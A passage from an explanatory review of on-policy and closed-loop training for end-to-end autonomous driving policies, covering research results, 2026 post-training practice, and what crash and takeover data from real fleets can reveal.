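Some evidence suggests that training on the policy's own driving helps most when errors have time to feed back. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, closed-loop training helped mainly when the car replanned often, which reduced but did not eliminate sensitivity to the replanning period. RoG-DAgger was competitive with other methods on Bench2Drive and substantially stronger in long-horizon tests.

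The best hint about traffic density comes from 75 scenes that Garcia-Cobo and colleagues selected for dense interactions. In those scenes, RoaD raised the distance between incidents from 0.28 to 0.75 kilometres, cutting incidents per kilometre by 63%, compared with 29% in the main test. But the 0.75 figure had an uncertainty of 0.23 kilometres, and the dense scenes came from a different collection than the main test scenes. When the researchers rebuilt the dense scenes with a different rendering method, fine-tuning raised the distance by less, from 0.33 to 0.58 kilometres.

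PS-GAIL showed a related benefit: training with many cars made a policy more robust as it took control of more of the traffic. None of these experiments included a direct test, which would run a cloned policy on the same routes at several densities, before and after on-policy training.

### Practice in 2026

Most current work trains a policy by cloning and then refines it in a step called post-training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, sort the methods by where the guidance comes from: a teacher, comparisons between pairs of drives, a reward, or a check that selects among the policy's proposals while it drives. Such a check can't add a manoeuvre that the policy never proposes.

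An NVIDIA guide describes AlpaGym, a tool that connects reinforcement learning to drives in the AlpaSim simulator and lets developers build rewards from the simulator's own metrics. But a policy trained and tested on the same metrics may learn to exploit what they fail to measure. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that a combined score can rise because the policy improves on one easy component.

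*Lao Siji* (2026) applies closed-loop post-training to a model in use in openpilot, a driver-assistance system. The model could keep its lane and follow a car but could not turn at junctions. Before this training, steering-related failures were 2.5 to 3.8 times as common as front collisions, so the training corrected only the car's sideways path. Nearly all the gain came from examples of the car correcting its own sideways errors. Without them, the policy did little better than after post-training on recordings alone. This is good evidence that drift still matters in a production model, though the tests were run in simulation.

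*Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* finds gaps between current research and industry practice, and notes that camera-based policies have made closed-loop training much more complex. Yang and colleagues found few tests on real vehicles, and those are hard to compare because they used different cars, sensors, routes and metrics.

### What driving on real roads can reveal

Road records can show how often a complete system crashes, but crashes are rare. Suppose two fleets differ only in how their policies were trained, and one crashes 20% less often. At about one crash per 800,000 kilometres, each fleet would need to drive roughly 280 million kilometres for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At San Francisco's rate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres, each would need to drive about 9 million kilometres.

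Besides training, real fleets differ in their sensors, maps, backup safety systems and choice of roads, all of which affect the crash rate. A low crash rate shows that the whole system works where it operates, but it doesn't show whether the learned policy has stopped compounding its errors or other software is catching them.

Takeovers, in which a human driver intervenes, are more informative about the policy. Just before a takeover, the car is in a situation that the policy got into by itself, and the human's response shows how to get out, much like a label in DAgger. Yang and colleagues describe several methods that train on records of takeovers, most of which use them as a fixed dataset for a single round. But the human usually intervenes only once a mistake has become alarming, so the records contain few corrections of small, early errors. The takeover also ends the policy's drive, so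 it is unknown whether the policy would have recovered.
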